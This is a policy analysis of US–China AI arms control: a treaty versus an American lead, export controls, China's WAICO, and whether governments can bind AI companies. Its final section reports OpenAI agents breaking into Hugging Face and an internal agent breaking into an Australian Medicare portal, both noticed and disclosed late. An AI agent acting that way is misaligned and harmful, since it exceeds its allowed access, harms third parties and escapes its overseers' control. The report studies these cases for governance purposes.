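Even when a democracy detects cheating, it may be slow to act. The Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China* notes that American politicians who had backed agreements with Moscow were reluctant to admit that those agreements had failed. The INF Treaty lends this some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019.

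### Why a lead might be safer than a promise

A promise protects the United States only while China keeps it, whereas a lead depends mostly on what Americans do. The restraint game from earlier in the report can show when a lead is the better choice. There, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, and a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Suppose the United States would keep a treaty, and China would cheat without being caught in time with probability *c*. The treaty is then worth 3(1 − *c*) to the United States. If racing from ahead is worth *L*, the lead is better when

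*c* > 1 − *L*/3

If the race is even and *L* is 1, the United States should reject the treaty only if it thinks China is more than two thirds likely to cheat. If the American lead is comfortable and *L* is 2, the threshold falls to one third. This helps explain why people who are confident in the American lead need less evidence that China would cheat before they reject a treaty.

But the result changes if any race, including one in which China cheats alone, carries the earlier example's 10 percent chance of a shared disaster worth −16. The lead's value falls from 2 to 0.2, and the treaty's becomes 3 − 4.6*c*. The treaty is then better if the chance of cheating is below about 61 percent. Someone who thinks China will probably cheat but also fears losing control of AI could reasonably support a treaty.

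Anthropic fears such a loss of control, yet in a May 2026 paper it called for a longer American lead. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington tightens export controls and curbs distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, authoritarian governments set them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic thinks quick action could "lock in a 12-24 month lead", as quoted by HODL FM, and claims that an elevenfold advantage in compute is possible.

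A rough calculation connects those two figures. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a factor of three a year, a follower with one eleventh of the leader's compute, but with the same algorithms, could match the leader's present model after

ln 11 / ln 3 ≈ 2.2 years

That is about 26 months, or 16 if the follower also doubles its compute every year. So an elevenfold advantage could plausibly support the length of lead Anthropic wants, provided the follower can't take shortcuts such as distillation.

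Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. Unlike Dodge and Hochberg, it says a longer lead would also improve the chances of cooperating with China on safety.

### McGuire's reading of the nuclear treaties

Chris McGuire makes the most detailed case for that last claim. He was the State Department's lead expert on US–Russia arms control policy during Trump's first term and later led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which he wrote during Xi's September visit, he argues that rivals have agreed to limit a strategic weapon only when they were already roughly equal or when one of them had concluded that it could not win.

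SALT I kept the overall balance, although it looks like an exception because it froze a Soviet advantage in missile numbers. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was ahead. The INF Treaty is his example of the second situation. The Soviet Union accepted the larger cuts because Gorbachev had decided that his country could not afford to continue the race.

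China is in neither situation. McGuire estimates that it is six months to a year behind, close enough to believe it can overtake the United States. He therefore calls a deal on AI development "exceedingly unlikely" for now. On this reasoning, the September dialogue and incident channel may be close to the most the two countries can agree on for now. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* (2026), though, his colleague Rush Doshi called even the dialogue "thinner than expected".

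China's lack of an experience like the Cuban missile crisis makes agreement harder still. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire also reports that Chinese military strategists blame Soviet arms control concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. He sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could let China catch up and hope that it behaves, wait for an AI disaster to frighten both sides, or apply "maximum pressure" by closing every gap in the export controls. He prefers the third, and estimates that it could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks that if China feared American AI and had given up on catching up, it would accept limits on both sides and keep to them for fear of being caught.

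Lopsided agreements are possible, but the stronger side may have to stay well ahead for as long as it wants them to last. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain could each have, largely because it could not afford to outbuild the Americans. In 1934 it gave notice that it was leaving. The INF Treaty also broke down after Russia recovered some of its strength.

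McGuire's plan has two other weaknesses. He wants China to see American AI as a profound threat, but Ferguson fears that Xi might strike first in that situation. A very long American lead would also give Washington less reason to accept limits on its own companies, as in the mathematical model where a leader far ahead sees no point in a bargain.

### How the export controls work

The United States claims authority over any chip made with American tools, wherever the factory is, which lets it restrict chips that other countries make. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, McGuire explains that five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the equipment for advanced chips. The first Trump administration used this authority against one company, Huawei, in 2020, and the Biden administration extended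 it to China as a whole. The policy has changed direction several times since.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden administration bars sales of the most advanced AI chips to China |
| April 2025 | Trump administration blocks the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell there |
| July 2025 | It allows the H20 again |
| December 2025 | It agrees to sales of the H200, a much better chip |
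| June 2026 | Commerce Department tells Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled |
| November 2026 | Commerce Department restricts remote access to chips in other countries |

Third Way's *Will Trump Give Away the Farm in Beijing?* criticizes H200 licences for letting Chinese customers buy a chip that was off limits under Biden. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department considers applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The rule required independent testing in the United States and capped a chip's sales to China at half of what American customers received.

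The June letter extended the controls from hardware to models. Dodge and Hochberg found it so vague that they could not tell whether it covered the models, their use or both. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Mythos and another model, Fable, from public release.

The rule the department posted on 16 November covers chip rental. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries, and data centres opened in Southeast Asia to serve them, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). McGuire said earlier in the year that the Chinese company DeepSeek could legally have trained an entire model on an American cloud service.

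Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, and that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Exporters must also keep records of who owns the data centre's customers. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, with an exception for American companies that file reports.

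The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed in the report's first section, that many chips would need almost four years to train the 400-billion-weight model described there. The rule therefore allows ordinary business use but makes it hard to rent enough compute for a frontier model.

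A court might still strike down the ban. The department used to advise that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export rules, and it had urged Congress to give it more authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The department now claims that the ban has existed since 2023.

### Smuggling and Chinese demand

Export controls can lengthen the lead only if they keep chips away from China, and so far they have a poor record. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. American agencies began investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, in 2024, but the administration did not blacklist it until November 2026, according to headlines collected by the Council on Foreign Relations. If Washington has this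 much trouble tracing chips its own companies sold, it would also struggle to verify a Chinese promise about them.

Approved chip sales don't always lead to orders or deliveries, so two seemingly contradictory reports about legal sales to China can both be true. Reuters reported that Washington approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a House committee. If these were all H200s, they would amount to 1,200 times the threshold in the remote-access rule. But Mint reported that Bessent said in November there had been a "paucity" of H200 orders because China was developing competing chips.

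ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that a Chinese regulator again told companies in September 2025 not to buy Nvidia's chips. By May 2026 China was refusing even exports that Washington had approved, according to ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap*. Yet DeepSeek and Alibaba both say they are short of compute, as McGuire points out. The government is probably accepting slower progress now to build up its own chip industry, and Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further American curbs to speed up that industry's growth.

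China's chip industry is far behind for now. McGuire estimates that Huawei will produce at most 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year. Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and under Huawei's own plans the gap will grow to 17 times in two years. Despite this hardware advantage, American models are only six to twelve months ahead. Rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation probably explain much of the difference. McGuire expects export controls to hurt China more as training runs grow, and thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough chips to complete a frontier training run in a reasonable time.

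### Do controls prevent cooperation?

Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's host on the podcast, supported the controls in 2022 but now doubts them. He thinks Washington had to choose between denying China the technology and recruiting it to help keep the technology from terrorists and rogue states, and that it gave up the second option by treating China as the enemy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also warns that the American approach risks conflict and undermines work on a global safety framework. In War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?*, Sam Bresnick writes that China suspects American talk of safety is a way to keep it in second place.

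McGuire replies that managing AI jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than a large American lead, and that China would not have cooperated in good faith anyway. He thinks the two countries could still cooperate on safety while competing, as Washington and Moscow did on securing nuclear weapons.

Export controls have not prevented talks. Xi asked for an AI channel in 2023, a year after the first chip ban, and he met Trump in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department posted its remote-access rule. But talks are easier to agree to than limits, and the controls may still make it harder for Beijing to accept limits. The controls are meant to hold China back, so Chinese officials have good reason to think that is Washington's aim.

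Mallaby also doubts that a lead of three to six months matters much, since a country with slightly worse models can make up for it by putting them to use faster. McGuire concedes this for a short lead but not for one of 18 to 24 months. The Institute for Law & AI argues that a truce makes more sense the closer two rivals are, because if both get powerful AI at about the same time, neither can use it to overpower the other.

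A longer lead would make the United States safer from China, but it would reduce the risk of an accident only if American companies used some of it to slow down. A company two years ahead could spend six months testing a model and still be in front. But Trump has ruled out slowing down, so under current policy companies would probably use the extra time to build more capable models. A lead over China also does little to stop terrorists from misusing an American model.

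### The lead as a bargaining asset

Some in this camp want to use the lead in negotiations. A column in Townhall (2026) argued during the Beijing summit that the 2024 Geneva talks "produced nothing because there was no leverage", and that the United States now has some. It proposed continued competition with guardrails on a narrow set of dangers, rather than giving the advantage away.

Washington has already bargained with export controls in trade talks. In November 2025 it suspended for one year a rule extending them to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Third Way opposes such trades, and McGuire wants export controls kept out of the AI talks. That could be difficult, because the Treasury helped write the November suspension and Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the talks with China.

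If chip export controls are never negotiable, all China gains by agreeing to limits is limits on American AI. That might be enough if China were two years behind and frightened, but at the current gap it probably isn't. China would most like better chips, which this camp refuses to offer.

### Acceptable guardrails and useful evidence

Most of the camp accepts guardrails that don't cap American development. McGuire supports a dialogue limited to safety, including the danger of bioterrorism. Bessent promotes the incident channel and the commitment on military decisions that he reported from Shenzhen. Dodge and Hochberg are the exception, and would rely on denying China the technology instead of on cooperation.

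McGuire also hopes that talks will eventually lead to modest limits on both countries' models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats a dialogue about reducing risk as an arms control negotiation. Bresnick expects little even from the incident channel, because China has difficulty communicating during crises. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

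The camp's case would be stronger if the lead clearly widened under tighter controls, especially if China then offered to limit its own models. The estimates so far show no trend. Mallaby put the gap at three to six months earlier this year, McGuire at eight months in May and at six to twelve in September, and Trump at a year or more. If Chinese companies are still only months behind in 2028 despite strict enforcement, McGuire's theory will look much weaker.

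Evidence that China had secretly broken an AI agreement would support Dodge and Hochberg's argument more than any evidence from Versailles. The incident channel could in principle provide such evidence, if Beijing knew that a Chinese agent had broken into American networks and didn't report it. But neither government has yet published a duty to report anything, so silence would not break the agreement.

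## China's case: shared rules, but not limits set by the leader

Chinese officials have called for global rules on AI since 2023, but they have not publicly named any limit they would accept on Chinese models. They want every country to have access to the technology and a say in its rules, and they suspect that a cap proposed by the leading country would mainly protect its lead. State newspapers make this argument more combatively than the government does. Some of China's best-known computer scientists have endorsed controls that their government has not.

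### Nuclear energy or nuclear weapons?

*‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), a July editorial in Global Times, a nationalist newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily, objects to treating AI as a weapon at all. It discusses a New York Times commentary suggesting that Americans see advanced AI as something like nuclear weapons, while China treats it more like nuclear energy, a less risky technology that countries can share and sell. The editorial calls the comparison imprecise but broadly right. Chinese experts tend to see AI similarly, as a source of economic growth, according to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026).

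Global Times blames American export controls and tighter access to frontier models on the view that AI is a weapon, so one country's progress is another's loss and only a monopoly brings security. Its writers expect these restrictions to fail because anyone can copy and retrain a model fairly cheaply. They argue that nuclear power is also dangerous, but governments kept it and managed the danger through common standards, technical cooperation and safety regulation.

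The editorial leaves out how countries share nuclear energy. Most buyers of reactors have to admit IAEA inspectors, who check that nobody diverts the fuel to a bomb. Suppliers also refuse to sell some of the most sensitive equipment, and China has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004. A fuller comparison would lead to something like Scharre's bargain, in which countries get access in return for accepting supervision.

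Global Times also calls technology neutral and says the risks depend on how people use it. That reasonably describes the use of AI for terrorism or fraud, but it doesn't cover an AI system escaping its developers' control, a danger that Chinese government documents do mention.

### What China offers instead

Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and China (2025) submitted its text to a United Nations commission on science and technology. The text describes AI's risks as hard to foresee and gives development and security equal weight. Under the initiative, every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and no country should use a technological monopoly to hold others back. The principle on monopolies is plainly aimed at American chip policy.

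The Chinese government added detail in July 2025 with its Global AI Governance Action Plan, three days after the Trump administration published a plan subtitled "Winning the Race". China proposed to share open-source technology, help poorer countries build computing infrastructure, and agree on technical standards. It also proposed safety guardrails, which included sorting AI systems by risk, testing them, and sharing information about threats and emergencies. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September is similar to the information sharing in this plan. The plan does not cap compute or capabilities, or create a body to carry out inspections.

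China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that month. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Neither the United States nor any European Union member was among the 29. Iran, Vietnam, Brunei, Togo and Sudan signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total had reached 38 by November.

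Under the agreement, as analysed by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, WAICO is to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, help members train people, coordinate their rules and technical standards, and support open-source development. It covers only civilian AI, so it could not address human control over weapons. Its functions do not include inspecting data centres, licensing models or limiting what a member may build. The IAEA, by contrast, inspects nuclear technology as well as promoting it.

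WAICO's voting rules favour China less than its role as founder and host might suggest. A council of all the members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two thirds of those present and voting, and two thirds of the members make a quorum. If all 38 signatories join, 26 would be a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision against China's wishes. China is still likely to have more influence than its one vote implies, since Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that China devised and has so far carried out alone. He thinks WAICO might one day write binding rules, which the United Nations would then find hard to ignore.

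WAICO may not be operating yet. Its founding agreement needs three ratifications, and China's legislature gave the first on 6 November, at the session covered in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two.

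The organisation is mainly for developing countries. Three days after the ratification, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation with the Global South, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Xi has promised 5,000 training places over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. The state-run newspaper Economic Daily complained in November that developing countries are badly underrepresented in AI governance. Their governments also have practical reasons to join. Kazakhstan's government stated in a notice that its purpose was to gain access to a forum for sharing expertise and narrowing the technological gap.

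A country can join WAICO without choosing China over the United States. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group that wants AI supply chains to depend less on China. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, notes this overlap and that Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration, though it also compares the two groups to the Warsaw Pact and NATO.

China's promises to these countries could complicate a nonproliferation deal with Washington. If China agreed to keep models like Mythos from spreading, it would be helping to deny a valuable technology to everyone else, including its partners in WAICO. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That objection would apply to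 a US–China cartel at least as much as to an American monopoly.

### Why terms from a stronger party are suspect

Tong Zhao, who studies nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* reports his explanation that the memory of the "unequal treaties" makes officials wary of deals that might slow China's development or keep it in second place for good.

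Foreign powers forced the unequal treaties on China from 1842, after Britain won the First Opium War with steamships and better guns. China ceded Hong Kong, opened ports to foreign trade and lost the power to try many foreigners in its own courts. It also had to keep its tariffs at about 5 percent, so until around 1930 it could not use them to protect new industries from foreign competition. A ceiling on AI training would have a very different purpose, but it would also be a limit on China's economic development proposed by a more advanced country.

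Recent American policy has strengthened this suspicion. According to the Cairo Review, researchers first discussed controlling compute as a way to prevent the misuse of AI in general, but by 2022 the idea had become a way to slow down China. Chinese officials who hear an American propose a compute cap for safety have already seen compute controls used against Chinese companies. Some in China also worry that requests to share safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese technology.

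The Baruch Plan is the clearest nuclear example of a leader's offer that a follower could not easily accept. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations in June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and had about nine of them. Under the plan, an international authority with its own inspectors would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock only once these controls were working.

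Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order: governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out controls. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb project while American bombs still existed. If the United States had accepted Gromyko's plan, it would have disarmed without being able to check whether anyone else was building a bomb. Under either plan, the Americans would have kept their knowledge of how to build one.

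Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to let foreign inspectors move freely around the Soviet Union. But the problem of who moves first applies to AI too. If Washington and Beijing signed the MIRI draft today, American companies would keep models like Mythos and Chinese companies could not legally train their own. China might accept such a cap if the Americans also locked away their best models, but Beijing would still need a way to check that they had.

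### China's own record on nuclear treaties

China rejected the 1963 test ban for much the same reason. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested in the atmosphere for years and could continue underground under the treaty. China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon, and its first test, in October 1964, was on a tower in the open air. The Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and said its purpose was to consolidate a nuclear monopoly.

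China had reason to think so. The Soviet Union had promised it a sample atomic bomb in 1957, then withdrew the offer in 1959, citing its test ban talks with the West as a reason. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or let the United States do it. Khrushchev did not take up the idea.

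| Agreement | What China would give up | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Atmospheric tests, before it had a bomb | Refused; it has never joined |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Freedom to help other countries get the bomb | Refused; it joined in 1992 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear tests, after far fewer than the United States | Signed on the first day; it has not ratified |
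| Three-way arms reductions, proposed since 2019 | Part of an arsenal much smaller than the other two | Refused |

Several things had changed by the time China joined the NPT. It had missiles that could reach the United States, and the treaty's unequal terms favoured it, because it had tested before 1967 and was therefore recognised as a nuclear power. Under Deng Xiaoping, China also wanted foreign reactors and trade, but its help for Pakistan's weapons programme hindered nuclear cooperation with the United States. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, it needed to repair its reputation. In June 1991 France announced that it would join, which would leave China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. Two months later, Premier Li Peng announced that China would join as well.

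Only some of this applies to AI. China does not yet have a model it considers equivalent to those missiles, although its companies may be months rather than decades from matching Mythos. It wants foreign chips, as it once wanted foreign reactors, but most Americans who favour keeping the US lead refuse to offer chips in negotiations. China also would not be isolated if it rejected limits, because Trump rejects them too.

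The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is a more encouraging example because China signed it while behind. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, and a ban on testing makes it harder to develop new warheads. But the rule was the same for everyone, more than a hundred countries had helped negotiate it or wanted it, and the United States had already stopped testing in 1992. China also bargained hard over verification, asking that on-site inspections require a two-thirds vote of the treaty's 51-member council before settling for 30 votes.

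This is evidence against the view that China will accept no limit until it has caught up, but weaker evidence that it would accept one on AI now. By 1996 China had enough weapons to deter an attack, and it finished a last series of tests less than two months before signing. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it. American officials have since accused China of secret tests, which Beijing denies. Still, the United States, as the leader, stopped testing before it asked others to stop, and no American government has tried that approach with AI.

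### How worried China is about AI

In some ways, China regulates its AI companies more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators removed more than 3,500 AI products in a 2025 campaign. However, much of the testing checks for politically or socially forbidden content, and a chatbot that avoids such content could still help someone break into a bank.

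China addresses loss of control mostly in documents that do not bind companies. In the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, a national standards committee wrote that it could not rule out future systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and competing with humans for control. The 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks, and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

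In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi again promised "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, according to China Economic Review. "Controllable" is ambiguous in Chinese policy because officials also use it for technology whose supply foreigners cannot cut off. Xi's statement in Shenzhen that AI must stay under human control is less ambiguous.

Chinese scientists have been much more specific. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought leading Chinese and Western researchers together since October 2023. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, warned that AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks within their lifetimes. They said no AI system should help make weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. They also called on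 governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Unlike Global Times, they found the nuclear comparison useful, citing how scientists and governments had worked together to prevent nuclear war.

These researchers do not speak for the state, but some who hold similar views are close to it. Xue Lan advises the government, and Yi Zeng runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. At an event in the US Capitol in April 2026, both called for global efforts to regulate AI and even to slow its development, according to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*. Chinese diplomats have also raised the idea of a pause.

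### Concern or tactics?

Sceptics suspect that China wants everyone to slow down because it is in second place. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suggests in the same article that China's stated concerns are performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". Sceptics can also point to China's conduct. In Geneva in 2024 the Chinese delegation turned from AI safety to chip controls. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, the accompanying documents omitted safeguards common at American companies. The article offers more charitable explanations for such laxity, including that Chinese models may not yet be powerful enough to be very dangerous, or that the companies lack the time and money for testing.

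The two readings are compatible. The Americans behind the Baruch Plan feared an atomic arms race and also wrote terms that suited the United States. Chinese leaders could likewise fear losing control of AI and welcome a pause that lets their companies catch up. An agreement depends on whether those leaders would give something up to reduce the danger.

Speeches reveal little about that. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Beijing would bear such a cost and that it would not. If a willing government would give a speech about AI risk 90 percent of the time and an unwilling one 80 percent of the time, hearing the speech should raise the observer's estimate only from 50 to about 53 percent. Now suppose China holds back one of its own best models because it is dangerous. If a willing government would do this 40 percent of the time and an unwilling one 5 percent, the estimate should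 rise to

0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 89 percent

If no such thing happens, the estimate should fall to about 39 percent. The numbers are invented, but with any similar numbers, the lack so far of a step that requires sacrifice is only mild evidence for the sceptics, especially while Chinese models remain behind the most dangerous American ones.

That excuse will weaken as Chinese companies approach the level of Mythos. Chinese regulators can already stop a release, so it should become clear whether they do so over cyberattacks and biological weapons as readily as over politics. Reporting a Chinese AI accident to Washington before the Americans discovered it would also suggest that Beijing is serious about shared rules, because the report would embarrass Beijing and gain it no obvious advantage in the race. Proposing a specific limit for both countries and a way to check it would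 be another sign, even if Washington rejected the proposal.

Chinese officials could reasonably apply the same tests to the United States. The Commerce Department's June letter led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos from public release, which was costly for a leading American company. But the letter was an export control, so Beijing may have seen it as another attempt to keep the technology from China.

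China's concern about AI risk can be tested without new technology, by seeing whether it keeps talking about AI during a quarrel over something else. In 2022 it broke off climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Two years later it suspended nuclear arms-control talks because of American weapons sales to the island. China could withdraw from AI talks as a punishment too if it sees them as a favour to America, but if it fears an AI accident, it would want the incident channel most when relations are bad. The next such quarrel may come in January, when the trade truce expires.

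## Can governments bind companies that build the technology?

Cold War treaties mostly limited weapons that governments owned, whereas frontier AI models belong to competing companies, which decide what to train and when to release it. The companies also have the information an agreement would depend on, such as how much compute went into a model, what it can do and whether an AI agent has broken into someone else's network. Before the US or Chinese government can promise the other much about AI, it needs legal power over its own companies and a way to find out what they are doing.

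During the Second World War, DuPont built and ran the government-owned reactors that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, for a fee of one dollar. From 1946 to 1964, American law barred private companies from owning such material. A commentary in the South China Morning Post contrasts this with the Genesis Mission, an American programme that combines Energy Department resources with those of technology companies, and concludes that the US government has gone from owner to "mere tenant".

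### One president, several chief executives

The American president alone decides whether to launch the country's nuclear weapons. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks, compares this with the power of chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to release a model that might eventually contribute to harming millions of people. Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful because it shows how much depends on one person. Members of Congress have tried to require more than one person's agreement before the United States uses nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear powers already involve several people in the decision.

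Gibbons also explains where the comparison fails. A nuclear launch could kill vast numbers of people within half an hour, whereas a released model causes harm later, when people misuse it. That delay gives a company time to block abusers or withdraw the model, provided it kept the weights on its own servers. A president's authority also comes from public office, so a treaty can restrict how he uses it, while a chief executive can release a product without anyone's permission unless a law forbids it.

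There is also only one American president, but there are several chief executives. Suppose five companies can each build a dangerous model, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

The real figure would be lower because the companies would see similar evidence. Still, an agreement has to bind the least cautious company in either country, and caution costs money. AI Frontiers points out that companies need to release their models widely to earn a profit, an incentive that missile contractors did not have.

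### Control without ownership in China

The Chinese state doesn't own DeepSeek, Alibaba or ByteDance, but it has more ways to direct them than the US government has to direct American AI companies. Their public AI services need registration and security assessments, and Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. The government can also act without a stake. In November 2020 regulators stopped a share sale worth about $37 billion by Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin.

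Beijing's discretion over its companies would probably let it impose a limit on them faster than Washington could. Beijing could also use that discretion to quietly let them ignore a limit, as Dodge and Hochberg fear.

A government can have power over a company without knowing what happens inside it. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, neither country's leading companies currently supply the information that an incident channel would need. China has no central body for AI safety. Its internet regulator, industry ministry, planning commission and science ministry each oversee part of the work, and some agencies lack the technical skill to do so. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which have no right to demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal logs.

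China may be moving toward tighter control of its AI companies. Delo reports that the country's internet regulator and planning commission have sent representatives into these companies to discuss restricting the release of their most advanced models. Since November 2025, companies that operate networks in China have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. But that rule seems to deal mainly with attacks on the operator's own network, so it may not apply if a Chinese company's AI agent breaks into an American hospital's network.

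### What OpenAI knew, and when

In November, Bessent described the incident channel as a way for each country to promptly tell the other about serious incidents involving its own models. The channel limits nothing, so it should be about the easiest AI agreement to carry out, but two incidents in the summer of 2026 show that it would still be hard.

The first was the break-in at Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

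| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace the activity to a test and advise that there is no need to stop it |
| 5 July | After a second alarm, staff take a compromised server offline. Testing resumes on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown party has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
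| 19 July | Another alarm at OpenAI, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Four days after the break-in ended, the company still thought it might be one of the victims.

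Suppose the victim had been a Chinese platform. On 16 July Beijing could have asked through the channel whether the attack was American. Washington would have had to say that it didn't know, which would have sounded evasive, or, worse, that the attack wasn't American, which would have been false, although the officials saying so might have believed it. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

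The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing evidence. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. A Chinese company might hesitate to share such evidence with an American one while it still suspected an attack by the US government. An incident channel could help if the two governments used it to pass technical evidence between companies as well as to issue warnings.

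The second incident took longer to become public. In June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government had to give to parliament. The dates below are in Australian time.

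| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not noticed the breach | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The news travels from a public inbox to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, 84 days before OpenAI's email. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent broke in, so the actual delay was about 83 days.

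OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the Australians a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws, and staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. When Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Altman in September, about a week before the email, the government had not been formally told of the breach.

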